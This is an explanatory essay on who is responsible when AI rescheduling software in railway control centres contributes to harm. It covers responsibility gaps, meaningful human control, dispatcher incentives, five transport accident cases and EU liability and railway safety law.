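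*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of responsibility gaps with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A similar distinction between knowledge and control is useful in a control centre. Better records would help if nobody can find out who set a weight, but they would only document the problem if the dispatcher has a duty to check and no time to do it.

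For railway rescheduling, the sceptics seem right about accountability. An organisation that chose, configured and supervises a tool owes an explanation for what the tool does, and cannot pass this duty on to the dispatcher by adding an "accept" button. The sceptics are less convincing if they mean that somebody must always deserve blame, because a result can be bad even when everybody took reasonable care.

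### Could a gap be acceptable?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI failures with the collapse of a bridge. When a bridge falls although its builders took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is culpable, provided that the risk was as low as technically possible and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object to leaving engineers to decide how much risk is reasonable. An engineer can estimate how many people will miss their last bus under each set of weights, but a wider group, including the people who take the bus, should decide how many is too many.

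In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which every option does some wrong. Suppose that either 40 people on one train or 35 on another must miss the last connection. The dispatcher will let somebody down either way, and may lie awake over it. Leaving the choice to software could spare the dispatcher that burden.

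But somebody chose the weights, so the burden has moved to an earlier decision. This may be an improvement, because the people who set the weights can spend months on them and consult the train operators. They should still expect questions, and the 40 people are still owed an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that people who find no fair target for blame may look for a scapegoat, who could be the dispatcher. A responsibility gap therefore relieves the dispatcher only if the employer and the public also accept that it exists.

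### Tracking, tracing and a dispatcher's click

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a theory of meaningful human control that aims to prevent responsibility gaps through design. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the theory places two conditions on the whole arrangement of people, software and organisations. Under the tracking condition, the arrangement must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must understand what the system can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may fairly hold them accountable for it, and be able to fulfil that role.

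One way to test tracking is to change a reason and see whether the train order would change too. Suppose the dispatcher knows about the last bus, but the program has no information about it. If the dispatcher lets 567 overtake on evenings when the bus will wait, and refuses on evenings when it won't, then the dispatcher and the software together track that reason. They don't track it if the dispatcher clicks "accept" after eight seconds on both kinds of evening. The log would show the same click whether or not the dispatcher had considered the overtaking.

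Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each decision with a click. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, might remain under meaningful human control without supervision. A program that has bus times and a rule about last connections might respond to the passengers' needs more reliably than a hurried dispatcher.

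Settling whose reasons are relevant is harder. The two train operators, their passengers and the regulator want different things, and no order of trains will satisfy them all. The condition helps a railway notice whose interests it has left out, but people still have to decide how much each interest counts.

The click passes the tracing test through the dispatcher only if the dispatcher has the time, knowledge and authority for a real review, so the same person could pass on a quiet day and fail during a storm. The arrangement as a whole can still pass during the storm if somebody else qualifies, such as a manager who knew the tool's limits and approved its use in those conditions.

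But one person must have both the knowledge and the capacity to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a gap in which only a car's designers have the technical skill to prevent accidents and only its drivers have the motivation. A control centre could have a similar split if a developer knows that the program ignores crews but never hears about the trains left without drivers, while the dispatcher hears about them every week without knowing what the program ignores. If nobody else fills the gap, the overtaking can't be traced to anyone, even though a person approved it.

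Mussi and colleagues list meaningful human control among the frameworks for designing human-AI collaboration in railways, power grids and air traffic control. The theory requires "sufficient" knowledge but doesn't specify how much, so a railway can't use it to determine whether a dispatcher needs 20 seconds or 90. This makes it more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a system is good enough.

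### One bad outcome, four paths

In a variation on the two-train example, 1234 is a heavy freight train and 567, behind it, carries 200 passengers. The software proposes that 567 overtake at the next station. In each of the four cases below, 1234 blocks the main track and the passengers sit in the dark for two hours.

- Accepted: The dispatcher approves the overtaking. 1234 slows down for the side track and stalls on a wet gradient, with its last wagons still on the main track.
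- Rejected: The dispatcher knows about the gradient and keeps the existing order. Beyond the station, the freight locomotive breaks down for an unrelated reason.
- Changed: The dispatcher moves the overtaking one station further on, where the side track is too short for 1234.
- Never read: The dispatcher is on the telephone about another train, the proposal lapses, and the locomotive breaks down beyond the station.

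The table shows what the people involved could have known or done beforehand.

| Path | Dispatcher | Employer | Supplier | Whoever set the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | could have refused, if aware of the gradient and given time | could have collected staff's knowledge of difficult places | could have warned that the model ignores stalling | could have demanded a larger saving before the program stops a heavy train |
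| Rejected | had a good reason and could not foresee the breakdown | could not foresee it, but could prepare to rescue the passengers | could not foresee it | could not foresee it |
| Changed | could have checked the length of the side track | could have required a check of every changed plan | could have made the program check the length | had little influence, because the dispatcher departed from the program's plan |
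| Never read | could not deal with both trains at once | could have counted unread proposals and added staff | could have made urgent proposals stand out | could have filtered out proposals with tiny savings |

If the dispatcher had two minutes to think and 20 years' experience of the gradient, they deserve some of the blame for accepting the proposal. If they had only 20 seconds, more of the blame belongs to the employer, which decided how many proposals one person would receive. If trains had stalled there before and dispatchers had reported it, but nobody changed the model, the employer and probably the supplier are culpable. If it was the first time, perhaps nobody is, but the employer and supplier would still owe the passengers an explanation and need to fix the model before the next wet evening.

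The rejection was a good decision with a bad result. Nobody deserves blame, unless the freight operator knew that its locomotive was failing and kept quiet. Yet this dispatcher may be the most likely of the four to become a moral crumple zone, because the log contains a plan in which 567 gets past. An investigator who sees only the log can't tell that 1234 might have stalled on the gradient and blocked the line anyway.

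A dispatcher who changes the proposal has more control over the plan than one who only accepts or rejects it, and should expect harder questions. But the program would probably have the length of the side track in its data. If it accepted the change without a warning, the supplier left out an easy check, and the employer bought or approved a tool that lacked that check.

When nobody reads the AI's proposal before it lapses, the trains run as they would after a rejection, but nobody has judged the proposal. The decisions that mattered were the employer's earlier ones about staffing and the number of proposals per desk. If, for months, a fifth of all proposals had lapsed unread, the managers either knew or should have found out. If their statistics count unread and rejected proposals together, they can't explain to a regulator what their staff decided.

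The dispatcher could know the circumstances of that particular evening, while the others could know what tends to go wrong over hundreds of evenings. It therefore makes little sense to blame the dispatcher for a recurring problem, or the developers for a problem with one locomotive. In some railways, the employer, the supplier and the people who set the weights belong to the same organisation. DB InfraGO, for example, develops ADA-PMB for its own dispatchers, so it would struggle to blame an outside supplier for much beyond the commercial optimiser.

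### Why rejecting is riskier for the dispatcher

If a dispatcher rejects a proposal, its forecast stays in the log and can make the refusal look like a mistake. If the dispatcher accepts a proposal that goes wrong, the log shows only that they followed their employer's tool, because nobody recorded what they would have done without it.

The comparison is unfair to the dispatcher who refused, because the forecast comes from the same program the dispatcher doubted. There seems to be no railway study of whether dispatchers respond to this imbalance, but a simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be.

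As in the earlier example, suppose that a wrong proposal adds 10 minutes of delay and a good one saves two. Let *q* be the probability that a given proposal is wrong. To keep delay low, the dispatcher should reject it when

10*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

which means whenever *q* is above about 17%. Now suppose that the dispatcher wants only to avoid blame, and that rejecting a good proposal brings four times as much blame as accepting a wrong one. The dispatcher will then reject it only when

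*q* > 4(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is above 80%. Between 17% and 80%, the dispatcher protects themselves by accepting proposals that the railway should want them to reject. The fourfold difference is invented, and most dispatchers surely care about more than their own record, but even a small difference pushes in the same direction.

Accepting the software's proposal may also protect the dispatcher from blame less than it seems to. Few people will ask why the dispatcher followed the software after an ordinary delay, but somebody will ask after 200 people have spent two hours in the dark. "The system proposed it" is then a poor answer, because the dispatcher's job was to check the proposal. The dispatcher therefore has a reason to accept doubtful proposals on ordinary days, but will still be blamed when one leads to a serious failure.

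If a tool is right 95% of the time, an employer can fairly ask why a dispatcher departed from its advice, provided the employer asks on the day, accepts a short answer and judges it by what the dispatcher knew at the time. Asking only after rejections that ended badly is much less fair. In the earlier calculation, more than half of the dispatcher's rejections were mistakes, yet checking the tool's advice still reduced total delay. If an employer punished every mistaken rejection, dispatchers would soon stop making the useful ones as well.

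## Who has been held responsible when transport automation failed, and who would be liable now?

No published court judgment or accident report appears to concern an AI rescheduling proposal. Few control centres use such tools, and the interlocking normally keeps trains apart whatever order the dispatcher chooses. A proposal may also have contributed to an accident without anyone recording its role.

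The closest guidance comes from five failures elsewhere in transport. At Bad Aibling, a signaller overrode a safety system that was working. After the derailment at Santiago de Compostela, judges had to decide whether a safety manager was guilty as well as the driver. On the Cambrian line in Wales, signallers relied on a display that was wrong. Near Überlingen, a machine and an air traffic controller gave a crew opposite instructions. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car killed a woman while its safety driver was looking at her phone. None of these people was deciding the order in which trains should run, so the cases can only show how investigators and courts have treated similar divisions of work between people and machines.

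### Bad Aibling, 2016: a signaller overrides the interlocking

On 9 February 2016, two regional trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, on a single-track line in Bavaria. The signaller at Bad Aibling, the next station, controlled both stations. He thought the trains would pass at Bad Aibling, so he cleared the train at Kolbermoor to leave. When he then tried to clear the other train out of Bad Aibling, the interlocking kept its signal at red because the track was already reserved for the oncoming train. He assumed that the equipment had failed and twice used a substitute signal, which lets a train pass a red one. Twelve people died in the collision.

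The signaller had noticed his mistake in time to raise the alarm. But his radio had two kinds of emergency call, and he chose the one that did not reach the drivers. According to *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the official report by the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, the other call could have prevented the collision.

The report attributes the accident to several errors by the signaller, but it also lists conditions that made them more likely. His panel lit up cleared routes in yellow on the neighbouring stretch of line, but not between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. The one lamp near the signals he was using there did not show which direction was reserved. A direction lock with its own indicators would have helped to prevent the accident, and a 1984 instruction had called for such locks on lines of this kind as funds allowed. The rulebook also omitted the obvious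 first step of finding out why a signal would not clear.

The signaller had been playing a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 6:41, although he had stopped by the time he used the substitute signals. Researchers at TU Braunschweig, whose analysis is annexed to the report, concluded that the game contributed directly to his confusion about where the trains would pass. The South Tyrolean news site STOL reported that his lawyers argued the trial had not proved this. DW's *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time* (2016) reports that the court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for involuntary manslaughter and bodily harm.

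Within a week of the crash, prosecutors had blamed human error. A railway expert quoted by STOL had said earlier that the technology does not allow human errors, because the train stops if a person makes one. The interlocking blocked the second route without showing why, so the signaller assumed a wrong reason. A dispatcher could similarly misjudge why an AI system has made no proposal.

### Santiago de Compostela, 2013: is the safety manager guilty too?

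On 24 July 2013, a high-speed train derailed at 179 km/h on a bend with an 80 km/h limit, killing 80 people. The driver had been on the phone and braked too late.

The train carried ERTMS, the European train control system, which automatically brakes a train that goes too fast. ERTMS had been causing unplanned stops and delays on the new line. In June 2012 the train operator, Renfe, switched back to an older Spanish system that did not enforce the speed limit on the approach to the bend, and the infrastructure manager, Adif, approved the change. The change was meant to last a month, according to Bustos (2026) in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, but ERTMS was still off 13 months later.

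The official investigation, CIAF's *Investigación del accidente grave nº 0054/2013 ocurrido el 24.07.2013* (2014), attributed the accident to excessive speed and named the phone call as a contributing factor. The European Railway Agency later criticised the investigation for lacking independence and paying too little attention to underlying causes, which suggests that safety investigators, too, can concentrate on the person closest to the accident.

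In July 2024, a criminal court convicted both the driver and Adif's former safety director and sentenced each to two and a half years. They had "breached the duty of care imposed on them by their duties", according to Spain in English's *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash*. The prosecutors had begun the trial seeking the director's conviction but ended it supporting his acquittal, according to Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026).

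In January 2026, the provincial court of A Coruña upheld the driver's conviction and acquitted the director. According to El País' *La Audiencia de A Coruña exculpa al cargo de Adif* (2026), it acquitted the director mainly because no rule in force at the time had obliged him to order another risk assessment of the bend, and no warning about the bend had reached him. The prosecution also had to prove that the missing assessment would almost certainly have prevented the derailment, and it did not. *Caso Alvia* (López Carbia, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that switching off ERTMS on the train had caused the accident. Bustos quotes several specialists who believe that a working ERTMS would have stopped the train.

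One of the three judges dissented. She held that there had been a duty to assess the risk properly and that somebody had consciously passed all of it to the driver (El Ideal Gallego, *Absuelto el exdirector de Seguridad del Adif por el accidente de Angrois*, 2026). The judgment is final, but the driver is not in prison. In October 2026 a judge suspended his sentence until the government decides on a pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). The victims' association complained that after 13 years nobody was responsible (Pérez Vilar, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, 2026).

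A railway manager who leaves out an automatic check because the dispatcher can reject bad proposals is in a similar position to the safety director. On the Spanish court's reasoning, showing that the check might well have prevented an accident would not be enough to convict the manager.

### Cambrian line, 2017: the display looks normal

Late on 19 October 2017, the signalling computer for the Cambrian lines in Wales restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. It should then have received the temporary speed restrictions again, but those for the coast line did not load, although the signallers' screen showed them as in force. The next morning, three trains ran without the restrictions and nobody reported a problem. The fourth passed a place limited to 30 km/h at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt. The restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing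 enough time to see a train coming.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains that the system's designer, Ansaldo STS, had intended signallers to check the data independently by looking at the screen. But a single software failure could affect both the loading of the data and the display, so a signaller checking the screen would have seen nothing wrong. Network Rail and an independent safety assessor had reviewed the design documents without spotting the weakness. The safety case also relied on documents from another project. That project later made changes that happened to fix the problem there, but nobody applied them to the Cambrian line.

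RAIB asked for a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to verify the restrictions, rather than recommending that they check more carefully. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, records two of the five recommendations as closed. No prosecution seems to have followed, which is unsurprising given that nobody was injured.

A dispatcher whose screen shows the same faulty train positions that the software used is as helpless as those signallers.

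### Überlingen, 2002: opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, one air traffic controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested. A visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines were out of action for maintenance. The controller noticed late that a Russian passenger aircraft and a cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany, and he told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board both aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. Both aircraft descended, because the Russian crew followed the controller's instruction while the cargo crew followed TCAS. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

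Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Russian crew had continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The managers of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had for years tolerated controllers working alone at night.

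In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person was fined. The controller never stood trial because a man whose wife and children died in the crash had killed him in 2004.

TCAS did not show the controller the instructions it had given the crews. A dispatcher working with software that can act by itself could be equally unaware of what the software had just done.

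### Tempe, 2018: supervising a self-driving car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at her phone.

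The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the Uber accident was the driver's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the accident.

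Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within days of the accident.

The closest railway equivalent is full automation under supervision, not a tool whose proposals a dispatcher has to approve.

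### How often does the nearest person take the blame?

| Case | Person nearest the failure | What else had gone wrong | Criminal convictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad Aibling | signaller misused a substitute signal | panel did not show the reserved direction | signaller |
| Santiago | driver was on the phone and braked too late | railway had switched off automatic speed supervision | driver; safety manager acquitted on appeal |
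| Cambrian line | signallers trusted a wrong display | one failure could affect both the data and the display | none known |
| Überlingen | controller noticed the conflict late | one person at work, contradictory rules | four employees, three of them managers |
| Tempe | safety driver was looking at her phone | poor risk assessment and supervision | safety driver |

In three of the four fatal cases, the only conviction that stands is that of the person at the controls. These cases seem to fit only partly the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which operators absorb the blame for a system they barely control. A phone had distracted each of the three operators, so the courts could find a breach of duty without deciding how automation affects an operator's responsibility. A dispatcher who has 20 seconds to judge a plan for 40 trains is not at fault in a comparable way.

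The accidents in the table are also a poor sample because they are well known partly for their high death tolls or dramatic trials. A less famous German case ended differently. After a derailment killed five people at Burgrain, near Garmisch-Partenkirchen, prosecutors accused a signaller and a district manager of failing to prevent it. STOL reports that the track was decayed and that the court acquitted both men. The law also affects the result, because German criminal courts can convict only individuals, although authorities can fine companies.

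Überlingen is probably the most useful case for a control centre. The managers in Zurich had known about the night shifts for years, and it was fairly easy to see what a second controller at his desk could have done. In Santiago, the prosecution had to prove what would have changed if someone had carried out an assessment. A manager who knows that a fifth of all proposals expire unread, and does nothing, is in a position closer to that of the Zurich managers than to that of the defendants in Santiago.

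### Why investigators and courts reach different conclusions

Accident investigators trace causes as far back as is useful for preventing the next accident, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty. RAIB labels some causes "probable" or "possible" and says that nobody should use its reports to assign blame or determine liability. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung likewise does not establish fault and works independently of any court case. One practical reason for the separation is that staff are more likely to admit mistakes to someone who isn't trying to convict them.

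A "possible" cause is enough to justify changing a display but not to send anyone to prison. At Bad Aibling, the dark panel was a reason to improve signalling panels and train signallers differently, even though it did not oblige the signaller to give a substitute signal without the required checks.

The timing can still be unfair to the accused. The Bad Aibling court gave its verdict in December 2016, 21 months before the final investigation report came out. The court had heard its own expert testify about the phone game, but it could not have read the investigators' full account of the panel and the rules. If the same happened after an accident involving rescheduling software, a dispatcher could be in prison before anyone had published an analysis of it.

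### Product liability: can an injured person sue the software supplier?

Compensation does not depend on a criminal conviction. An injured passenger's newest route to compensation under EU law is the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Under it, manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must turn it into national law by that date. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which was unclear about whether software by itself counted as a product.

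The new directive removes that doubt by defining software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. DB InfraGO develops ADA-PMB for its own dispatchers, and under the old rules it could have argued that it had never put the tool into circulation. That defence would probably fail for a version it first puts into service after the deadline, such as the integrated one due by the end of 2027. An update to an existing version falls under the new rules only if it changes the product substantially. The maker of the commercial optimiser inside ADA-PMB could also be liable if the optimiser was defective.

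A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and the effect of any learning after the sale. This test fits rescheduling tools poorly because a plan that makes a train 20 minutes late is bad but not unsafe. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to private property and data, but not lost time or lost earnings from a missed appointment. An injured person would therefore have to show that the tool's proposal did more than delay a train, perhaps by stranding passengers or forcing staff to move trains without the interlocking's protection.

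Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. Few passengers could do this for an optimiser with thousands of constraints, so the directive helps them in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
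- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the injured person only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

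The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for a machine-learning system that behaves in ways nobody had seen before, although some member states may exclude the defence.

The directive also weakens a manufacturer's defence that a person made the decision. If a defect and a careless dispatcher together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, though it may then try to recover part of that from the dispatcher's employer. But a clear warning that the software does not account for something, such as whether a heavy train can restart on a gradient, could lead a court to find that the product was not defective.

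### When somebody has to have been careless

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given similar help to people bringing claims based on carelessness, by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore remain a matter of national law, and a claimant suing a dispatcher or an employer cannot rely on the presumptions that apply against a software manufacturer.

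Employers often have to pay for their staff's mistakes, but the rules differ between countries. A French employer is generally liable if an employee carelessly injures somebody while working. If the claim isn't based on a contract, a German employer can avoid this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. It is still liable for its own carelessness, such as giving one dispatcher more proposals than anyone could check. The dispatcher can be personally liable too, although German labour law usually makes the employer bear the cost of slight negligence.

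Railway companies can also be liable without having been careless. Under EU passenger law, a train operator is liable if an accident in the operation of the railway injures a passenger on its train. It can't avoid liability by blaming another train operator on the same tracks or the infrastructure manager, which the law treats as working for the operator. German law also makes railway companies, including infrastructure managers, strictly liable for injuries in railway operation, up to a lump sum of €600,000 per person, except in cases of force majeure.

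The Santiago judgment shows that the party punished for an accident may not be the one that pays for it. Only the driver has a criminal conviction, but he and Renfe are both civilly liable, and Renfe's insurer has to pay the victims more than €22 million, according to El País. About €12 million is for the families of the dead and €10 million for the injured.

To convict a person of criminal negligence in Germany, prosecutors must prove that the accused failed to take the care their job required, that they could have foreseen the harm and that proper care would have prevented it. The maximum sentence for negligent homicide is five years.

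### An injury after an accepted or a rejected proposal

Suppose the earlier example of freight train 1234 happens in Germany in 2028, with rescheduling software that an outside supplier sold in 2027. 1234 stalls on the gradient if the dispatcher accepts the overtaking, and breaks down further on if the dispatcher rejects it. Either way, a passenger on 567 falls in the unlit carriage during the two-hour wait and breaks a hip.

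| Defendant | What the passenger must prove after an accepted proposal | What the passenger must prove after a rejected one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator of 567 | an accident in railway operation caused the injury on its train | the same |
| Infrastructure manager | up to the cap, an injury in railway operation; above it, carelessness by the company or its staff | the same, but carelessness is harder to find |
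| Software supplier | a defect, the injury and a causal link, with help from the presumptions | a different defect, because the proposal never took effect |
| Dispatcher | a careful colleague with the same time and information would have refused | a careful colleague would have accepted, and the overtaking would have prevented the injury |

The passenger would be wise to claim first against the operator of train 567, whose liability doesn't depend on whether the dispatcher accepted or rejected anything. The operator might dispute that a fall in a stationary train is an accident in railway operation, but the passenger could give a good answer by pointing to the power failure and the long wait.

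The passenger has a realistic claim against the supplier only if the proposal was accepted. The passenger could argue that software which stops heavy freight trains should take account of whether they can start again, and could ask the court to order the supplier to disclose how the model treats gradients. The supplier would reply that its product only affects delays and that a broken hip is not a typical result of a bad train order. That argument might defeat the presumption of causation, and the passenger would then have to rely on the rule for technically complex cases.

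The passenger could sue the supplier if false information on the screen had led the dispatcher to reject a good plan, but the dispatcher rejected this one because of the gradient, which was a good reason. If a defect caused the breakdown, the maker of the freight locomotive is a more likely defendant. To win against the dispatcher, the passenger would have to show that train 1234 would not have stalled in the side track. The software's forecast would be weak evidence of that because it did not account for the gradient.

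A prosecutor's task would be even harder. Negligence would be difficult to prove if the dispatcher had never heard of trains stalling there and accepted the proposal with 20 seconds to spare. The case would be stronger against a dispatcher who knew about the gradient, had two minutes and clicked "accept" while playing a game. A manager who had read several reports of stalled trains and left the software unchanged could also face charges, but the prosecutor would have to prove that changing it would have prevented the injury.

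## What does railway law require of human control?

Railway law applies when a company introduces the software, before anyone has been hurt and a court has to examine a decision. Most railway rules require an organisation to manage a risk, and only a few require a person to make a decision.

### Safety duties belong to companies

The central EU law is *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Railway Safety Directive. It requires member states to make each infrastructure manager and train operator responsible for operating its own part of the railway safely. This responsibility covers traffic control and applies whether a person or a program chooses the train order. If DB InfraGO let software decide by itself whether train 567 overtakes train 1234, the company would still have the same duty to control the risks.

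Suppliers whose products could affect safety also have duties. They must make sure that a product meets its specified conditions for use, and they must warn the companies concerned if they learn of a malfunction that creates a safety risk. These duties do not reduce the railway's own responsibility.

Infrastructure managers and train operators must each have a safety management system, the organisation and procedures with which they control risk. Under this system, they must document who is responsible for what, keep staff competent and identify new risks when equipment alters how people and machines work together. The directive also requires them to apply knowledge of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, and to promote a culture of mutual trust. Punishing staff every time they rejected a proposal and the outcome was bad would be hard to reconcile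 with that requirement.

The European Commission's Regulation 2018/762 sets more detailed requirements, including a systematic approach to human factors that takes account of people's limits. Staff to whom a company delegates safety tasks must also have the authority, competence and resources to carry them out. If a railway relies on a dispatcher's check to keep people safe, 20 seconds per check looks like too little time to meet the resources requirement. But that requirement covers only safety tasks, so it doesn't protect a dispatcher whose check affects only punctuality.

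The EU's operating rules, in Regulation 2019/773, leave the infrastructure manager to set procedures for managing trains in real time and recovering from disruption. The rules are stricter about who may authorise unusual movements. A driver needs the signaller's permission to pass a signal at danger, and the rules define signallers as staff, so the law requires a person to act in degraded operation. Staff must be competent for both degraded and normal operation, but the EU licence for train drivers has no equivalent for dispatchers. The employer decides whether a dispatcher is competent, and the national safety authority supervises the employer.

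### Is a new dispatching tool a significant change?

A company that changes something on the railway has to follow the common safety method in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The regulation's term for this company is the "proposer", which never means the software that proposes train orders. For ADA-PMB, the proposer is DB InfraGO. A manufacturer can be the proposer in some approval procedures, but an infrastructure manager that buys and introduces a tool can't leave the assessment to the seller.

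The company first considers whether the change affects safety. If it doesn't, the company can skip the rest of the method. Mussi and colleagues' argument that rescheduling can't create a dangerous situation would justify skipping it, but that argument is too optimistic for a tool that might propose movements outside the interlocking's protection.

If the change affects safety, the company's experts use six criteria to judge whether it is significant. The table applies these criteria to two versions of a dispatching tool. The entries are plausible judgements, not DB InfraGO's assessment.

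| Criterion | Proposals in a separate window | Execution unless the dispatcher objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst credible result of a failure, given other safeguards | staff follow a bad plan, but the signaller and interlocking remain | a bad plan takes effect unseen, and only the interlocking remains |
| Novelty | a new screen beside familiar procedures | a new role for both the software and the staff |
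| Complexity | low, because the tool controls nothing | higher, because the tool requests routes |
| Difficulty of monitoring and intervening | low | higher, because staff have to notice what the software has done |
| Difficulty of going back | low, because staff can close the window | higher if staff have lost practice or the railway has cut posts |
| Earlier small changes | few | the pilot, the integrated display and the accept button all count |

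The last criterion requires a company to consider together the recent safety-related changes that it did not judge significant. This matters because railways tend to introduce such tools in steps. Each step may look minor, even if together the steps turn a tool that advises into one that acts by itself.

The regulation has no points system for judging whether a change is significant, so two competent teams could disagree about the same tool. If the company decides that the change is not significant, the European Commission expects the company to use its own safety method. The company must keep a written justification and summarise such decisions in its annual safety report. No one independent of the company has to check the decision beforehand.

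### The dispatcher as a safeguard

For a significant change, the company describes the system, including its human elements, and then lists the hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Passengers missing the last bus is not a hazard, but passengers climbing out of a stranded train onto the tracks would be an accident waiting to happen. The list, called the hazard record, might contain entries like these:

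| Hazard | Possible safeguard | Who manages it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan needs movements that the interlocking can't protect | the software marks them and the signaller can refuse | infrastructure manager |
| A heavy train stalls and strands the passengers behind it | the software avoids stopping heavy trains on the gradient | infrastructure manager, with train weights from the freight operator |
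| Proposals distract a signaller during an emergency call | the software holds them back until the call ends | infrastructure manager and supplier |
| The software fails in a storm and staff can't cope without it | staff practise without it | infrastructure manager |

The infrastructure manager can't simply assign the second hazard to the freight operator. Under the regulation, a transferred hazard counts as controlled only when the other company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

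The company can then show that a risk is acceptable by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the tool with a similar system that has proved safe in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A comparison requires similar functions and operating conditions, so a line where dispatchers check every proposal would be a poor reference for the parts of the Munich–Lindau line where signallers use ADA-PMB alone.

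An explicit estimate may involve very strict limits. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company doesn't have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. "Directly" means without any further failure, so these limits would rarely apply to a tool whose plans still have to pass through the interlocking. They also don't apply to a dispatcher's attention, because the regulation's definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions.

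A railway still needs evidence before it can count on the dispatcher's attention. If it writes "the dispatcher checks the proposal" into the hazard record as the safeguard, the check becomes a safety requirement, and the railway must demonstrate that the dispatcher can meet it. An explicit estimate would be difficult, because the result must not change much when an assumption changes slightly. In the earlier invented example, a catch rate of 75% instead of 30% would cut the wrong proposals that get through from 3.5 to 1.25. Until the railway has measured the real rate, it can hardly say how much protection the check provides.

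A railway company can avoid having to prove that the dispatcher's check works by arguing that the interlocking already controls every hazard, so safety law doesn't require the check. This argument is reasonable if the dispatcher's decisions can only affect delays, but it is a poor one for a tool used during disruption, when staff are more likely to work without the interlocking.

### Who checks the assessment?

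An independent assessment body reviews the process and its results. The company chooses this body unless the law designates one, and can choose a department or individual within the company if they meet the requirements for competence and independence. The assessor can't dictate which of the three ways of justifying a risk the company uses. The company also decides how to respond to the assessor's report, but must explain any disagreement in writing.

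Finally, the company declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. This makes clear that the company, rather than the dispatcher or the software, answers for the decision to introduce the tool. The company must then keep the hazard record up to date while the tool is in use, so it should check reports of trains stalling on a gradient against that record.

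An assessor can still miss a weakness, as one did on the Cambrian line. A program that learns on live traffic would pose another problem, because after a few months it would differ somewhat from the system the assessor had reviewed.

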